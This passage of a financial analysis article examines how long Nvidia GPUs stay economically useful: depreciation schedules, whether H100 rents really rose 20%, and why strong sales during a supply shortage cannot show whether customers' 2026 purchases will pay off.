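The company receives the same cash in both cases. If nobody wants the GPUs after three years, the company that chose six years has to write off the remaining $6 billion, and its total profit drops to $3 billion. Its managers and lenders will have spent three years thinking the business was three times as profitable as it really was, and may have bought far too many GPUs as a result. If the GPUs keep earning $5 billion a year for six years, the shorter schedule was too pessimistic.

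A GPU can keep running long after it stops being worth the electricity and space it uses. An old chip may still be fine for smaller models or work that isn't urgent, and Nvidia argues that customers can move its GPUs from training to inference as they age. New software also helps older chips stay useful. This flexibility gives Nvidia's chips an advantage over a custom chip designed for one kind of model, which could lose most of its value when developers change their methods.

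However, if Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra, as Kress said in August, an operator with limited power has a strong reason to replace even fairly new Blackwell racks. It would keep them only if it couldn't get enough Vera Rubin systems or if the 30-fold gain applied to just some of its work. Nvidia can be right about both its old chips' durability and its new chips' superiority while supply is short, but that will be harder once customers can buy as many new racks as they want.

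### Did H100 rents rise by 20%?

In May Kress cited the rise in H100 and A100 rents as evidence of durability, and said customers were still making money from fully depreciated GPUs.

The 20% increase in H100 rents is Nvidia's own figure. Patience repeats it and concludes that GPUs earn money beyond their accounting lives, but he cites no separate price data. Other evidence of a shortage in 2026, including the jump in memory prices, makes an increase plausible but doesn't confirm its size.

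The A100 is a better test of useful life than the H100 because Nvidia introduced it in 2020, about two years earlier. If people were paying more for it in 2026, some AI chips remain useful for six years. But many A100s were sold after 2020, so the average one still in use may be less than six years old.

A yearly increase also doesn't show whether the original purchase paid off. Suppose an H100 rented for $4 an hour when it was new and $2 in January 2026. A 20% rise would bring the rent to $2.40, still 40% below the original rate. An owner who had expected $3 at that age would still be disappointed. Judging the investment would require the chip's purchase price and its full rental history.

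Rents also depend on the shortage that kept Nvidia's sales high. If demand slowed, customers would probably stop renting the oldest and least efficient chips first, and rents for those chips could fall long before the chips stopped working.

### What growth through November can't settle

Nvidia's revenue rose to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, 42% more than in the first quarter. On December 1, Kress repeated the forecast that revenue would grow 75% in fiscal 2028 and said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

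In Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth in 2027*, Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities called the August forecast more credible because demand had spread from hyperscalers to AI clouds, governments and industrial companies. Having more kinds of customers protects Nvidia if one of them changes its plans, but less so if several depend on the same AI laboratory or investors.

During a shortage, strong sales mostly reflect how much Nvidia can produce. Demand could fall by a tenth or a fifth without affecting revenue, as long as it stayed above supply. The equipment that customers bought in 2026 has to earn money into the 2030s, so its first few months of use can't show whether it was a good investment.

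Nvidia also needs AI use to keep growing, because its sales depend largely on how much new computing customers add. Suppose customers have 100 racks, and in one year they replace a fifth of them and add another 50. They buy 70 racks and end up with 150. If their use of AI then levels off, they need only about 30 replacements a year, and Nvidia's sales would drop by 57% even though people use AI as much as before. If each new rack does several times the work of an old one, customers would need even fewer.

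A shorter useful life would make that drop smaller. If racks lasted three years, the same customers would buy about 83 racks while they were growing and 50 after they stopped, a fall of 40%. Shorter lives would therefore hurt cloud companies' profits but bring Nvidia more replacement orders, provided those companies could still afford them.
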